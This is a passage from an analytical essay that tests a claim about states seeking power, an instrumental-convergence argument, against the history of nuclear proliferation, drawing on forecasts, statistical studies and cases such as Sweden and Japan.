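Many early forecasters went further than Thayer and assumed that any state able to build the bomb would do so. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reviews six decades of predictions by American intelligence agencies and outside experts. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey, later defence secretary, wrote that no country had "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Canada was probably a counterexample even then. The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to make them since 1957, and they described its mood as hostile to a national nuclear force.

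Also in 1960, the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technology and industry to work out which countries could build a bomb. It put twelve countries in its first tier, which could each produce two to four plutonium weapons within five years. It listed eight more that had the money and the political will but lacked trained people, and six that had the technical capacity but lacked the money. Four of these 26 countries later built the bomb: France, China, India and South Africa. So did three states that were not on the list, as Yusuf reports it: Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Industrial capacity in 1960 was therefore a poor predictor of which countries would build the bomb and which would not.

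In 1963 American officials were already trying to separate a country's ability to build the bomb from its desire for it. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces part of a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, sent President Kennedy that February. McNamara estimated how many years each country would need before a first test and rated its motivation. Canada needed one or two years, but its motivation was "very low". Egypt needed more than ten, but its motivation was "moderate to high". India's motivation was low and Japan's very low, but both depended on what China did. McNamara expected that eight states might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had done so by then, India and South Africa did so later, and the other four never have.

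A month later Kennedy warned the public, without giving the ratings, that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of that decade seven had them, or eight counting India, which had tested a device in 1974 but had not yet turned it into a weapon. In 1966 Beaton, who had been one of the optimists four years earlier, named 24 further states that might join the nuclear powers by 1995, but only Pakistan and South Africa did.

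A 1975 CIA study was fairly good at identifying states that would seek the bomb, but much worse at identifying states that would get it. It listed ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Pakistan and South Africa were again the only ones to succeed, so as a forecast of new nuclear powers the list was wrong about eight of the ten. But seven had a weapons programme at some point, according to the dates that Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, compiled for a statistical study. They mention that another researcher, Ariel Levite, also counted Egypt as having tried and Libya as still trying, which leaves Spain as the only one of the ten not counted as having sought the bomb.

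Yusuf attributes the early exaggeration partly to forecasters who focused on technology instead of intent, and finds that outside experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. *Predicting Proliferation* covers the agencies' broad projections. Their individual judgments look better in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), which draws on close to 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of the testable assessments were correct, and accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s. The 80 per cent figure is limited evidence of skill, because most countries do not start a programme in most years, and a forecaster who always answered "no" would also be right most of the time. The improvement is more informative, because it suggests that analysts who ask what a particular government wants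 can do much better than those who know only that it could build the bomb.

By 1985 the US National Intelligence Council had also concluded, in a memorandum that Lavoy quotes, that the incentives to build the bomb in developing countries "have not been as strong as once thought", and that over the previous decade the drawbacks had grown while the expected gains had shrunk. If the council was right, some of the forecasts failed because they wrongly assumed that threatened states would gain from the bomb (premise 3), so their failure does not show that states turn down gains.

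### Counting the states that tried

Researchers usually divide the path to the bomb into stages. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set with three: exploring the idea of nuclear weapons, pursuing them through an active programme, and acquiring them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one, and ten that acquired deliverable weapons (today's nine nuclear powers and South Africa). About two thirds of the states that explored the idea never got a bomb, but more than half of those that launched a programme did.

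Premise 4 is about threatened states that were able to build the bomb, but these counts are not limited to such states. A rough test is to look at the twelve countries in the National Planning Association's first tier, which the Association chose for their ability to build it. Three of them did: China, France and India. Sweden had a programme, by Jo and Gartzke's dates, and Levite adds Canada, Italy and Switzerland as states that tried and gave up. Seven of the twelve therefore tried at some point after the Second World War.

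Some of the twelve do not belong in a test of restraint. McNamara gave no estimate for Czechoslovakia and East Germany, noting only that the Soviet Union prohibited them from building a bomb, so they were not really able to. Six others, including France, had an American security guarantee, through the NATO alliance or, in Japan's case, a separate treaty. One can argue that a guarantee removes most of the threat. The proportions change a good deal as these states drop out:

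| States counted | Number | Tried at some point | Built the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Without Czechoslovakia and East Germany | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Also without the six under an American guarantee | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The last row contains China, India, Sweden and Switzerland. All four tried to get the bomb, and two succeeded. A critic of the pursuit claim can point out that three quarters of the able states in the first row went without nuclear weapons, and a defender can reply that every able state without a protector, in the last row, sought them. The pursuit claim is about what agents seek, so the number of states that tried is more relevant than the number that built, and it is much less favourable to the critic.

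Four states are too few to prove anything, and each exclusion is debatable. France had the same guarantee as Italy and built the bomb anyway, so a guarantee does not always remove the motive. China was still formally allied with the Soviet Union when it tested its bomb in 1964, although the two had fallen out by then. Levite also defines trying broadly, whereas Jo and Gartzke do not think that Switzerland, Canada or Italy had a weapons programme at all. By their list, three of the four states in the last row tried.

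### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are famous examples of restraint. Both were under military rule in the 1970s, refused to join the NPT, and ran secret nuclear projects, but in 1990 they jointly renounced nuclear explosives. Jo and Gartzke date Argentina's weapons programme from 1976 and Brazil's from 1978, and describe Brazil as reacting to Argentina. On this account, they were rivals who began a nuclear race and later chose to abandon it.

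Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, find little evidence of a nuclear race between Argentina and Brazil. In an appendix, they try to identify the adversaries of every state that explored or pursued nuclear weapons, and they find none for Argentina. Argentina and Brazil had last fought each other in 1828. They jointly opposed the NPT as discriminatory, and when the United States pressed West Germany not to supply Brazil in 1977, both called for closer nuclear cooperation with each other. In 1973 Argentina had turned down a German reactor deal that included the latest uranium enrichment technology and chosen a Canadian one without it, which would have been an odd choice for a government that wanted a bomb.

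Argentina built a secret enrichment plant after the United States cut off supplies of enriched uranium to countries outside the treaty. The plant was meant to enrich uranium to about 20 per cent, enough for a reactor or a nuclear-powered submarine but well short of the 90 per cent that weapons need. Monteiro and Debs conclude that Argentina wanted technological independence and energy, and that it gave up its secret work when cooperation with Brazil and the United States became a better way to get them. They reach a similar conclusion about Brazil. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote the admiral who ran Brazil's navy ministry from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

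The coding is open to question because Argentina lost a war to Britain, a nuclear power, over the Falkland Islands in 1982, which might seem to make Britain an adversary. But if Argentina was neither threatened nor seeking a bomb, its decision to go without one is unsurprising. In that case Argentina doesn't belong in the test, and Brazil probably doesn't either.

Other well-known cases drop out in the same way. Jo and Gartzke list ten states whose programmes ended without a weapon: Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq, Argentina, Brazil and Romania. Germany and Japan stopped because they lost the Second World War, and Iraq stopped mainly because of war and international inspectors. Excluding these three and the two South American countries leaves five. South Korea gave up after the United States promised to protect it, Taiwan gave up under foreign pressure, and Romania's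 programme ended when its dictatorship collapsed. Only Sweden and Yugoslavia look like threatened states that had no protector and chose for themselves to go without the bomb.

The list could also include Australia and Algeria. According to Monteiro and Debs, Australia began a nuclear effort in 1956 out of fear of China and dropped it in 1961, and Algeria faced both Morocco and Libya before it gave up in 1993. Jo and Gartzke do not count Australia, because they regard its work as part of the British programme. A limitation that is harder to fix is that Monteiro and Debs identified adversaries only for states that had at least explored the bomb, so their appendix omits any threatened country that never considered it. They also define an adversary as a country that the state itself saw as a threat serious enough to warrant nuclear weapons. A government that seeks the bomb tends to leave more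 evidence of such a fear than one that doesn't, so this definition may make threat and pursuit look more closely connected than they are.

### Secret programmes

A government that wants the bomb usually has good reason to hide its intentions, and American analysts misread Israel for this reason. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, a secret American estimate of October 1964 gave a better than even chance that India would soon build a bomb. In the same estimate, analysts thought Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided whether to build one. Jo and Gartzke date the start of Israel's programme to 1955, nine years earlier.

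Historians have more documents than those analysts did, but they still disagree. Jo and Gartzke date India's first programme from late 1964, when the prime minister authorised work on a nuclear explosive. Lavoy believes that by 1966 India had been running a covert programme for over a decade. Jo and Gartzke's codebook gives two starting dates for Yugoslavia, 1948 in the heading of the entry and 1953 in its text. Summaries of a single source can also differ. The Belfer Center at Harvard, which published Bleek's paper, says 17 states launched programmes, while another research centre's notice of the same paper gives 16.

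Such mistakes can make the count of abstainers too high or too low. A government that ran a small programme and closed it before anyone noticed will be recorded as never having tried, which exaggerates restraint. But researchers may also mistake civilian work for a weapons programme. For states that never declared a programme, Jo and Gartzke use the year in which nuclear activity, such as building reactors and enrichment plants, noticeably increased, though some of these states may have wanted electricity. They date Iran's programme from 1974 because the Shah's government set up an atomic energy organisation and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States that year.

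The same rule makes it hard to tell whether technical ability leads states to seek the bomb. If researchers infer a weapons programme partly from advanced nuclear technology, states with that technology will appear to seek weapons more often, whatever their governments intended.

### What the statistical studies found

Statistical studies test which features of a state correlate with starting a nuclear weapons programme. The main difficulty is that few states have started one. The capability data in Jo and Gartzke's codebook cover 192 countries and 8,278 country-years (one country in one year) from the late 1930s to 2002. Their dates give 24 programme starts in that period, including two each for India, Yugoslavia and Iran. That is about one start for every 345 country-years.

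Singh and Way analyzed their data with a hazard model and a multinomial logit model. The hazard model estimates the chance that a state which has not yet reached a stage will reach it in the coming year, given its circumstances at the time. The multinomial logit model estimates the chances that a state is in each of several categories, such as exploring or pursuing the bomb. Singh and Way found that the spread of nuclear weapons was strongly associated with a state's level of economic development, an external threat, the lack of a guarantee from a great power, and weak ties to the world economy. Realists would expect threats and guarantees to matter.

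Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, treated having a weapons programme and possessing a weapon as separate steps. Only states with a programme can reach possession, so comparing states that have the bomb with all others would mix up the reasons for wanting it with the reasons for succeeding. They measured technical ability by giving each state a point for each of seven resources, including uranium deposits, nuclear engineers, electricity and the capacity to make nitric acid. They found that security concerns and technical ability help explain which states form programmes, while security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics help explain which states possess weapons.

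They also found that members of the NPT were less likely to start a programme, but that the treaty had not deterred the spread of nuclear weapons across the system as a whole. The first result is hard to interpret. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, points out that countries were not randomly assigned to the treaty. A government with no interest in the bomb would gladly sign, so members might start fewer programmes even if signing had no effect.

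Studies disagree about whether civilian nuclear programmes make states more likely to seek weapons. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries which received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a security threat. But Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. The two measured somewhat different things, since a country can receive training or a research reactor without running a power station. Fuhrmann's result fits the idea that a threat matters more when a state has the means to act on it, which is also part of Debs and Monteiro's theory of willingness and opportunity.

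Mark Bell asked in 2016 how far one should trust any of these findings. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, describe how Bell put 31 variables from earlier studies through three kinds of test:

- Extreme bounds analysis repeats a statistical model many times with different combinations of the other variables. If threat seems to matter in one version and not in most of the others, the original finding depended on the choice of version.
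- Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and then uses it to predict the rest. This catches models that merely describe the cases they were built on.
- Random forests combine a large number of decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the cases into groups. They can pick up complicated patterns, for example if threat matters only for rich countries.

Most of the variables did not robustly explain which states had sought or acquired nuclear weapons. The models predicted new cases poorly, hardly better than an extremely simple model. In the random forests, no variable consistently explained or predicted the outcome.

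These results are a serious problem for Thayer's claim. If a threat were sufficient for building the bomb, and researchers measured threats properly, threats should strongly predict new programmes in a test like this. But a weak statistical result does not show that threats have no effect, and Bell did not think it did. With one start in 345 country-years, a model that always predicts "no new programme this year" is right 99.7 per cent of the time, so a better model can add little accuracy. Researchers may also be measuring the wrong thing, since they tend to record past disputes or the strength of a neighbour's army, whereas a government acts on the danger its leaders perceive.

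Solingen and Malnight agree with most of Bell's criticisms but attribute the problems more to how the variables were measured than to the subject itself. Their own domestic political explanation concerns whether a country's rulers depend on opening its economy to the world, and they note that this was not among Bell's 31 variables. Earlier studies used the volume of trade instead, which would have misclassified South Korea in 1964, when President Park Chung-hee had turned to an export strategy but the country still traded very little. They also object that most of the models add up the effects of separate variables, although one variable may matter only in the presence of another. An average effect would hide, for example, that a threat may have a large effect on a state without allies and almost none on a state with a strong one.

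In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) argue that researchers seldom check whether their findings hold for different start and end dates. They add that the studies leave out prestige and the power of bureaucracies, which are hard to measure. This affects how we should interpret the measured effect of a threat, because an atomic energy agency that wants a bigger budget may use a foreign threat to justify a bomb it wanted anyway.

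More recent work suggests that part of the trouble comes from treating the whole nuclear age as one period. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow 2024) fitted statistical models to data from a limited span of years, tested them on other periods, then moved the span forward and repeated the process. The factors that predicted proliferation changed over time. Kaplow had expected this because nuclear technology has become easier to get, the strategic environment has shifted, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has existed since 1968. A model that fits the 1950s may therefore be of little use for the 2000s.

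This is not in itself evidence against instrumental convergence. States could have wanted power just as much in 2000 as in 1950 and acted differently because the consequences of seeking the bomb had changed. But we cannot infer a fixed tendency to seek the bomb from the historical average. In an earlier study of the years 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when others had violated its rules more often in recent years. A state's restraint therefore seems to depend partly on whether it expects other states to show restraint.

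### What this means for premise 4

Premise 4 was that many threatened states that could have built the bomb went without it. The studies reasonably support the idea that threats make a state more likely to start a nuclear programme. Singh and Way found this, and Jo and Gartzke found it too, using different data and methods. But Bell's tests give reason not to put much weight on the size of the effect.

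A threat can raise the chance of a programme considerably and still leave most threatened states without one. If being threatened tripled the average rate of one start per 345 country-years, about 23 per cent of threatened states would start a programme within thirty years. The average rate includes many countries that could not have built a bomb, so the figure for able states would be higher. The twelve countries of 1960 give some idea of how much higher. Ten of them were free to build a bomb, and of those ten, seven tried and three succeeded.

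Premise 4 is true if it means that most threatened and able states ended up without the bomb. Thayer's claim that a threat is sufficient is false unless a state with a strong ally doesn't count as threatened. But premise 1 is that capable agents usually seek power, and a state that ran a weapons programme for twenty years before closing it was seeking power during that time. If the critic counts only states that never tried to get the bomb, far fewer threatened and able states remain, and most of those had a protector.

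The critic's better evidence comes from states that tried to build a bomb and then stopped, though they were still threatened and nobody had promised to defend them. Jo and Gartzke date Sweden's effort from 1946 to 1969. When Sweden stopped, the Soviet Union was just as close and far better armed than it had been in 1946.

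## Whether building the bomb gives a state more power

Sweden's decision to stop is only puzzling if a Swedish bomb would have been worth having. Premise 3 of the argument from restraint holds that nuclear weapons are a major form of power and that threatened states would gain from having them. The first half sounds too obvious to discuss, but "power" can mean at least three things here:

- Destructive capability is how much a state could destroy.
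- Influence is how far it can get other governments to do what it wants.
- The range of outcomes is how many different futures it could bring about if it chose to.

The bomb increases a state's destructive capability. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) gives estimates of about 84,000 deaths if a Hiroshima-sized bomb exploded over Houston, and about 356,000 if the largest bomb in the American arsenal did. But the usefulness claim is mainly about the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, which POWER and Tarsney's model are also meant to capture. An agent with some arbitrary goal gains from being able to bring about more futures, but the ability to destroy a city helps with rather few goals.

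Building a bomb can increase a state's destructive capability while reducing the number of futures it can bring about. Suppose two neighbouring states have no nuclear weapons, and the first can have any of three futures: an open border with the second, a wary peace, or the conquest of a disputed province with its better army. It builds a bomb, and the alarmed neighbour builds one too. The first state can now also bring about a future in which both countries lie in ruins. But the neighbour will no longer open the border, and the province has become too dangerous to seize, so the first state has two possible futures instead of three. If we give each future a random value between 0 and 1, as in the examples of POWER, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3. If the neighbour had not reacted, the state would have had four futures, and the best of four averages 4/5. Whether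 the bomb increases this kind of power therefore depends on how other states respond.

Real governments want some things much more than others, above all to survive, rather than valuing futures at random. So we also need to know whether the bomb gets them what they want most.

### Whether nuclear states get their way

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop another state from doing something, from compellence, which aims to make it do something. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, tested whether nuclear weapons help with compellence. Their data cover 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force if it didn't get one. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.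 A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and the target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| Target has none, other factors held constant | 24% | 40% |

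Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for other factors, including the balance of conventional forces and what was at stake, the overall difference in how often nuclear and non-nuclear challengers' threats succeeded could easily have been due to chance. So the data don't show that having the bomb makes threats more or less likely to succeed.

Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to the kinds of demands states usually make. A nuclear weapon can't free a hostage, and it can't take a city without destroying it. Using one would also bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. A state has usually been living without the thing it demands, so getting it is seldom worth those consequences, and the target knows this. The United States had nuclear weapons, but North Korea still did not release the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran did not release the embassy hostages in 1979.

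Nuclear powers don't seem to do badly because they make greater demands; if anything, they ask for less. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent of those made by non-nuclear challengers.

Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and came to the opposite conclusion. He argued that a state with more warheads than its opponent expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one, and the side willing to run more risk tends to win when each is waiting for the other to back down. Kroenig (2013) also criticized the data on threats. In an earlier version of the results, almost nothing predicted whether a threat would work, not even the stakes or the conventional military balance, and some of the models implied that weaker states coerce better than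 strong ones. Kroenig concluded that something was wrong with the data.

In the same online exchange, Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that the side with more warheads won just 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, and compared this to a coin flip. Their own list does not support the comparison, because eight of the other ten crises had no winner and the side with fewer warheads won only two. Their better point is that several of the ten victories were successes of deterrence. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, for example, the United States sent warships and China did not attack Taiwan, but it did not give up anything it had either.

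CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) suggests that both sides could be right: nuclear weapons may be poor tools of coercion in general, but having the larger arsenal may still help when two nuclear powers confront each other and the risk of nuclear war is real. But the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects the case for superiority outright and calls its theoretical foundations incoherent.

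Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, object that most of these studies test whether states with nuclear weapons win their disputes, even though nobody threatened to use the weapons in most of those disputes. They find only ten nuclear threats since 1945 that were meant to compel, and judge that about three of them worked: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis (where both sides got something), and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

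Downes and Glaser also expect that arsenal size does not predict who wins most crises. Governments know roughly what weapons their opponents have, and those with little chance of winning give way early. The states still in the dispute when it becomes dangerous are therefore fairly evenly matched in strength and determination. The exception is a threat that takes the target by surprise, as in 1945. They keep this distinction in the published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026). If they are right, data on threats miss some of the bomb's influence, because they don't include disputes that a weaker state never entered.

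These findings offer little encouragement to a government considering its first bomb. A small new arsenal is at a disadvantage against a superpower's large one if Kroenig is right, and makes little difference if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right. The most encouraging result for a newcomer is Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal's finding that a state with nuclear weapons is more likely to prevail in a crisis if its opponent has none. But they counted victories in crises of every kind, and Sechser and Fuhrmann, who counted only responses to explicit demands, found no such advantage.

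### Protection

The case for the bomb is stronger when a state wants it for protection, as most threatened states do. A state can credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons against an invading army because its survival is at stake, whereas the same threat over a fishing dispute is hard to believe. Fuhrmann quotes Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, which credit the Soviet arsenal with making enemies "respect our borders and our rights". The United States overthrew the government of Iraq in 2003 and helped to overthrow Libya's in 2011, and Fuhrmann notes that trying the same with North Korea would be far riskier.

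States with nuclear weapons have still been attacked. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Pakistan started the Kargil War with India in 1999. These attackers were trying to take limited pieces of disputed territory, not conquer the nuclear state, so the cases fit the idea that the bomb protects a state's survival and not much else.

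In a 1988 article, *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist John Mueller argued that the superpowers would have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons, since both were fairly content with what they had and both remembered the Second World War. In his view, the prospect of another conventional war was enough to deter them, and nuclear weapons added little. His argument is hard to test because the Cold War happened only once. It also applies best to rivals that are content, and a state that fears a discontented neighbour would want the stronger deterrent.

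Statistical studies have not settled whether nuclear weapons deter war. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that two nuclear-armed states are not significantly less likely to fight a war with each other, whereas earlier work had implied that they are 2.7 million times less likely. Pairs in which only one state has the bomb had more low-level conflict, but not more wars. These results depend on how one adjusts for lasting differences between pairs of states, and a deterrent effect reappears with other methods. Because there have been so few nuclear pairs and so few wars, the belief that the bomb deters invasion rests more on reasoning and leaders' statements than on statistical evidence.

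### When a bomb makes its owner less safe

Even if the bomb deters invasion, a state may be less safe with it, because the bomb can make an invasion or a nuclear strike more likely in the first place. The political scientist T. V. Paul based his explanation of nuclear restraint on this possibility in *Power versus Prudence* (2000). A state that arms may push its neighbours to arm as well, turn a mild rivalry into a serious one, and lose the friends it relied on. A prudent government will therefore consider how its bomb would affect other states' fears as well as its own.

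Paul thought that whether this calculation favours restraint depends on how much conflict there already is. In a calm region, a state has good relations to lose and few attacks to deter. Where there is a bitter and lasting rivalry, relations are already bad and the danger of attack is real, so the bomb does less diplomatic damage and gives more protection. Paul would expect Canada or Sweden to abstain, and India, Pakistan or Israel to build the bomb.

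The Soviet Union and Pakistan are counterexamples to the claim that the bomb generally harms its owner. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin reportedly told the leaders of the Soviet project to "Provide the bomb – it will remove a great danger from us." Pakistan, which had lost a war to India in 1971, became more determined to arm once it believed that India had brought nuclear weapons into South Asia. Both states had rivals that were already ahead, so they had little to lose by provoking those rivals into arming.

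Building the bomb still had drawbacks for the Soviet Union and Pakistan. The Soviet test of 1949 helped persuade President Truman to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and the United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1990 over its nuclear programme. Both governments evidently thought the protection was worth it, and it is hard to say they were wrong, because neither country has suffered a full-scale invasion since. Premise 3 looks true of these two states.

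Paul's theory covers these cases, but it could fit almost any outcome if we judged how bitter a rivalry was by whether the state went nuclear. We have to judge the rivalry by something else, such as how often the rivals had fought. Pakistan and India are easy to classify that way. Sweden is harder, because it had not fought a war since 1814 but was close to a superpower.

### Sweden

Sweden's defence research institute began studying atomic weapons within weeks of the Hiroshima bombing in 1945. In 1954 its supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly recommended that Sweden acquire them. Sweden belonged to no alliance and meant to stay neutral in a war, so it could not openly rely on another country's nuclear weapons. Military planners envisaged about a hundred small weapons for use against an invasion fleet, the harbours it would need and the troops it had landed. They hoped to make an invasion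 too damaging to be worthwhile for the Soviet Union, which would have other enemies to fight.

The plan was technically realistic. Sweden had its own uranium and chose reactors that ran on natural uranium and heavy water, so it could produce plutonium without buying enriched fuel abroad. Its first research reactor started in 1954, beneath a Stockholm engineering college. A 1958 CIA assessment, which Fuhrmann cites, named France, Canada and Sweden as the only non-nuclear countries that could have the bomb within five years. By the mid-1960s Swedish scientists knew a good deal about weapon design, but they lacked the plutonium and a plant to separate it.

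The governing Social Democrats were split. The party's women's federation came out against the bomb in 1956, and so did the foreign minister, Östen Undén. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first leaned towards having it, as did most of the military and the Conservative opposition. Erlander kept the party together by putting off the decision. In 1958 the government refused to fund bomb design but funded research into protection against nuclear attack, which also taught the researchers a lot about bombs. The following year a party committee recommended that Sweden neither build the bomb nor rule it out, and the government called this policy "freedom of action".

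Three considerations became more important while the government waited, and one was money. Advocates had presented nuclear weapons as a cheap way to add firepower, but the defence budget would have to cover reactors, a separation plant and the means of delivery. Officers who had liked the idea of the bomb liked it less when it competed with new aircraft for funds, and the air force in particular had to pay for a costly fighter, the Viggen.

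Another argument against the bomb was that it would make Sweden a target. In a war between the superpowers, the Soviet Union might have left a non-nuclear Sweden alone, or attacked it with conventional forces. If Sweden had a few dozen bombs, Soviet planners would have had a reason to strike its airfields first, and with nuclear weapons. Supporters replied that without the bomb Sweden would be open to nuclear blackmail. Both risks could be real, and which was greater depended on whether Sweden could protect enough of a small arsenal from a first strike to retaliate.

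Many officers and officials also expected help. A government inquiry found in 1994 that Sweden had secretly prepared to receive military assistance from NATO countries in the 1950s and 1960s. No country had promised to defend Sweden, but its leaders had reason to think the United States would not let the Soviet Union take it. American officials also made clear that they did not want a Swedish bomb.

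By the mid-1960s the military leadership had stopped asking for one. The government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970.

Critics of the pursuit claim can't treat Sweden as a clear case of a state refusing useful power. By the time it stopped, its own generals doubted that the bomb would make the country safer, so premise 3 was doubtful too. But prudence doesn't fully explain the outcome either. If the Social Democrats had been united behind the bomb in 1958, Sweden might well have started production before the drawbacks became clear. Opponents of the bomb delayed the choice long enough for the strategic arguments to settle it. The case also shows how the description "had no protector" can mislead. Sweden looked like such good evidence of restraint because it had no security guarantee, but it acted as though it had part of one.

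### Holding the option without using it

For about ten years, Sweden's policy was to stay close to a bomb without building one. Being able to build a bomb without having one is called nuclear latency, and seeking it deliberately is called hedging. Latency is common. In a talk on the book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) reports that 33 countries have enriched uranium or separated plutonium since the 1940s, at about 250 sites ranging from laboratories to industrial plants. In almost every year of the nuclear age, far more states could make a bomb than had one.

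Fuhrmann argues that latency can give a state influence in three ways. One is deterrence by proliferation, in which the state threatens to build the bomb if others do something it dislikes. Gamal Abdel Nasser said in 1961 that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. He threatened only to possess the bomb, which is a fairly mild punishment but an easy threat to believe.

In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb after a war starts and use it in that war. An attacker has to take this threat seriously only if it expects a long war. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and probably no non-nuclear state could assemble a bomb that fast.

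Deterrence by doubt relies on the suspicion that the state may already have a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Saddam Hussein might have one, and Iraq had begun a crash programme that aimed to produce one by that April. This doubt did not deter the coalition, which attacked and drove Iraq out of Kuwait in four days.

In Fuhrmann's theory, whether latency works depends on three conditions. The state needs known enrichment or reprocessing plants, since producing fissile material is the slowest part of making a bomb. The dispute has to be serious enough that others would believe the state might arm. And for the first mechanism, the state has to show restraint, because a threat to build the bomb has no force if everyone thinks the state will build it anyway. Restraint also makes rivals less likely to attack the programme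 or to arm themselves. But it weakens deterrence by doubt, which depends on others being unsure whether the state already has a bomb.

To test this, Fuhrmann measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. When one state acquired enrichment or reprocessing capability without racing for a bomb, the pair's positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least six years. When that state was racing for a bomb, their positions became 10 to 32 per cent less similar. Fuhrmann also found that latent states that showed restraint had fewer international crises, and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons.

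The voting measure is imperfect evidence of a latent state's influence, because two rivals also vote more alike if the latent state moves towards its rival. Governments may also choose restraint because relations are already improving. Fuhrmann compared similar pairs before and after the change, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

Other scholars are more sceptical. Kenneth Waltz thought that latent states could not deter serious threats and would rush to arm in a crisis, and Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded in 2017 that latency by itself brings few security benefits. Iran's experience partly supports their view. Its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that mastering the fuel cycle would make it foolhardy to attack Iran, but Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. Fuhrmann could answer that neither attacker believed Iran was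 showing restraint.

### Japan

Japan is the standard example of a latent nuclear power. It has an enrichment plant, decades of experience in reprocessing, and a large industrial economy. At the end of 2023 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of this was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel, but nearly 9 tonnes were in Japan. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock would be enough for about a thousand. The agency inspects this material, and plutonium from power reactors is harder to make into a reliable weapon. Even so, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year. Fuhrmann mentions other estimates ranging from under six months to two years.

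Japan is a strong illustration of Paul's argument. A few months after China tested its first bomb in 1964, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told President Johnson that Japan ought to have one too if China did. In 1967, however, his government proposed that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country, and parliament confirmed these three non-nuclear principles in 1971 (Lu 2026, *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*). A secret study for the government in the late 1960s concluded that Japan could make a bomb but would be worse off for it. Japan would alarm its neighbours and become isolated, and with so many people crowded into a few cities, it could not survive a nuclear exchange.

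Some Japanese officials have valued latency in its own right. Fuhrmann quotes a former defence minister who said that it provides "a tacit nuclear deterrent". An unnamed defence ministry official told an interviewer that Japan would probably begin building the bomb if a North Korean missile hit the country, even a non-nuclear one. Latency would then deter North Korea through the threat that Japan would build the bomb and possibly strike back later.

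Japan's three non-nuclear principles are under more pressure in late 2026 than they have been for a long time. The government is revising its three main security documents and plans to finish by the end of the year. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in October that Japan still upholds the principles but that there is room to discuss their wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi has said repeatedly since July that nuclear policy should be open to debate "without taboo".

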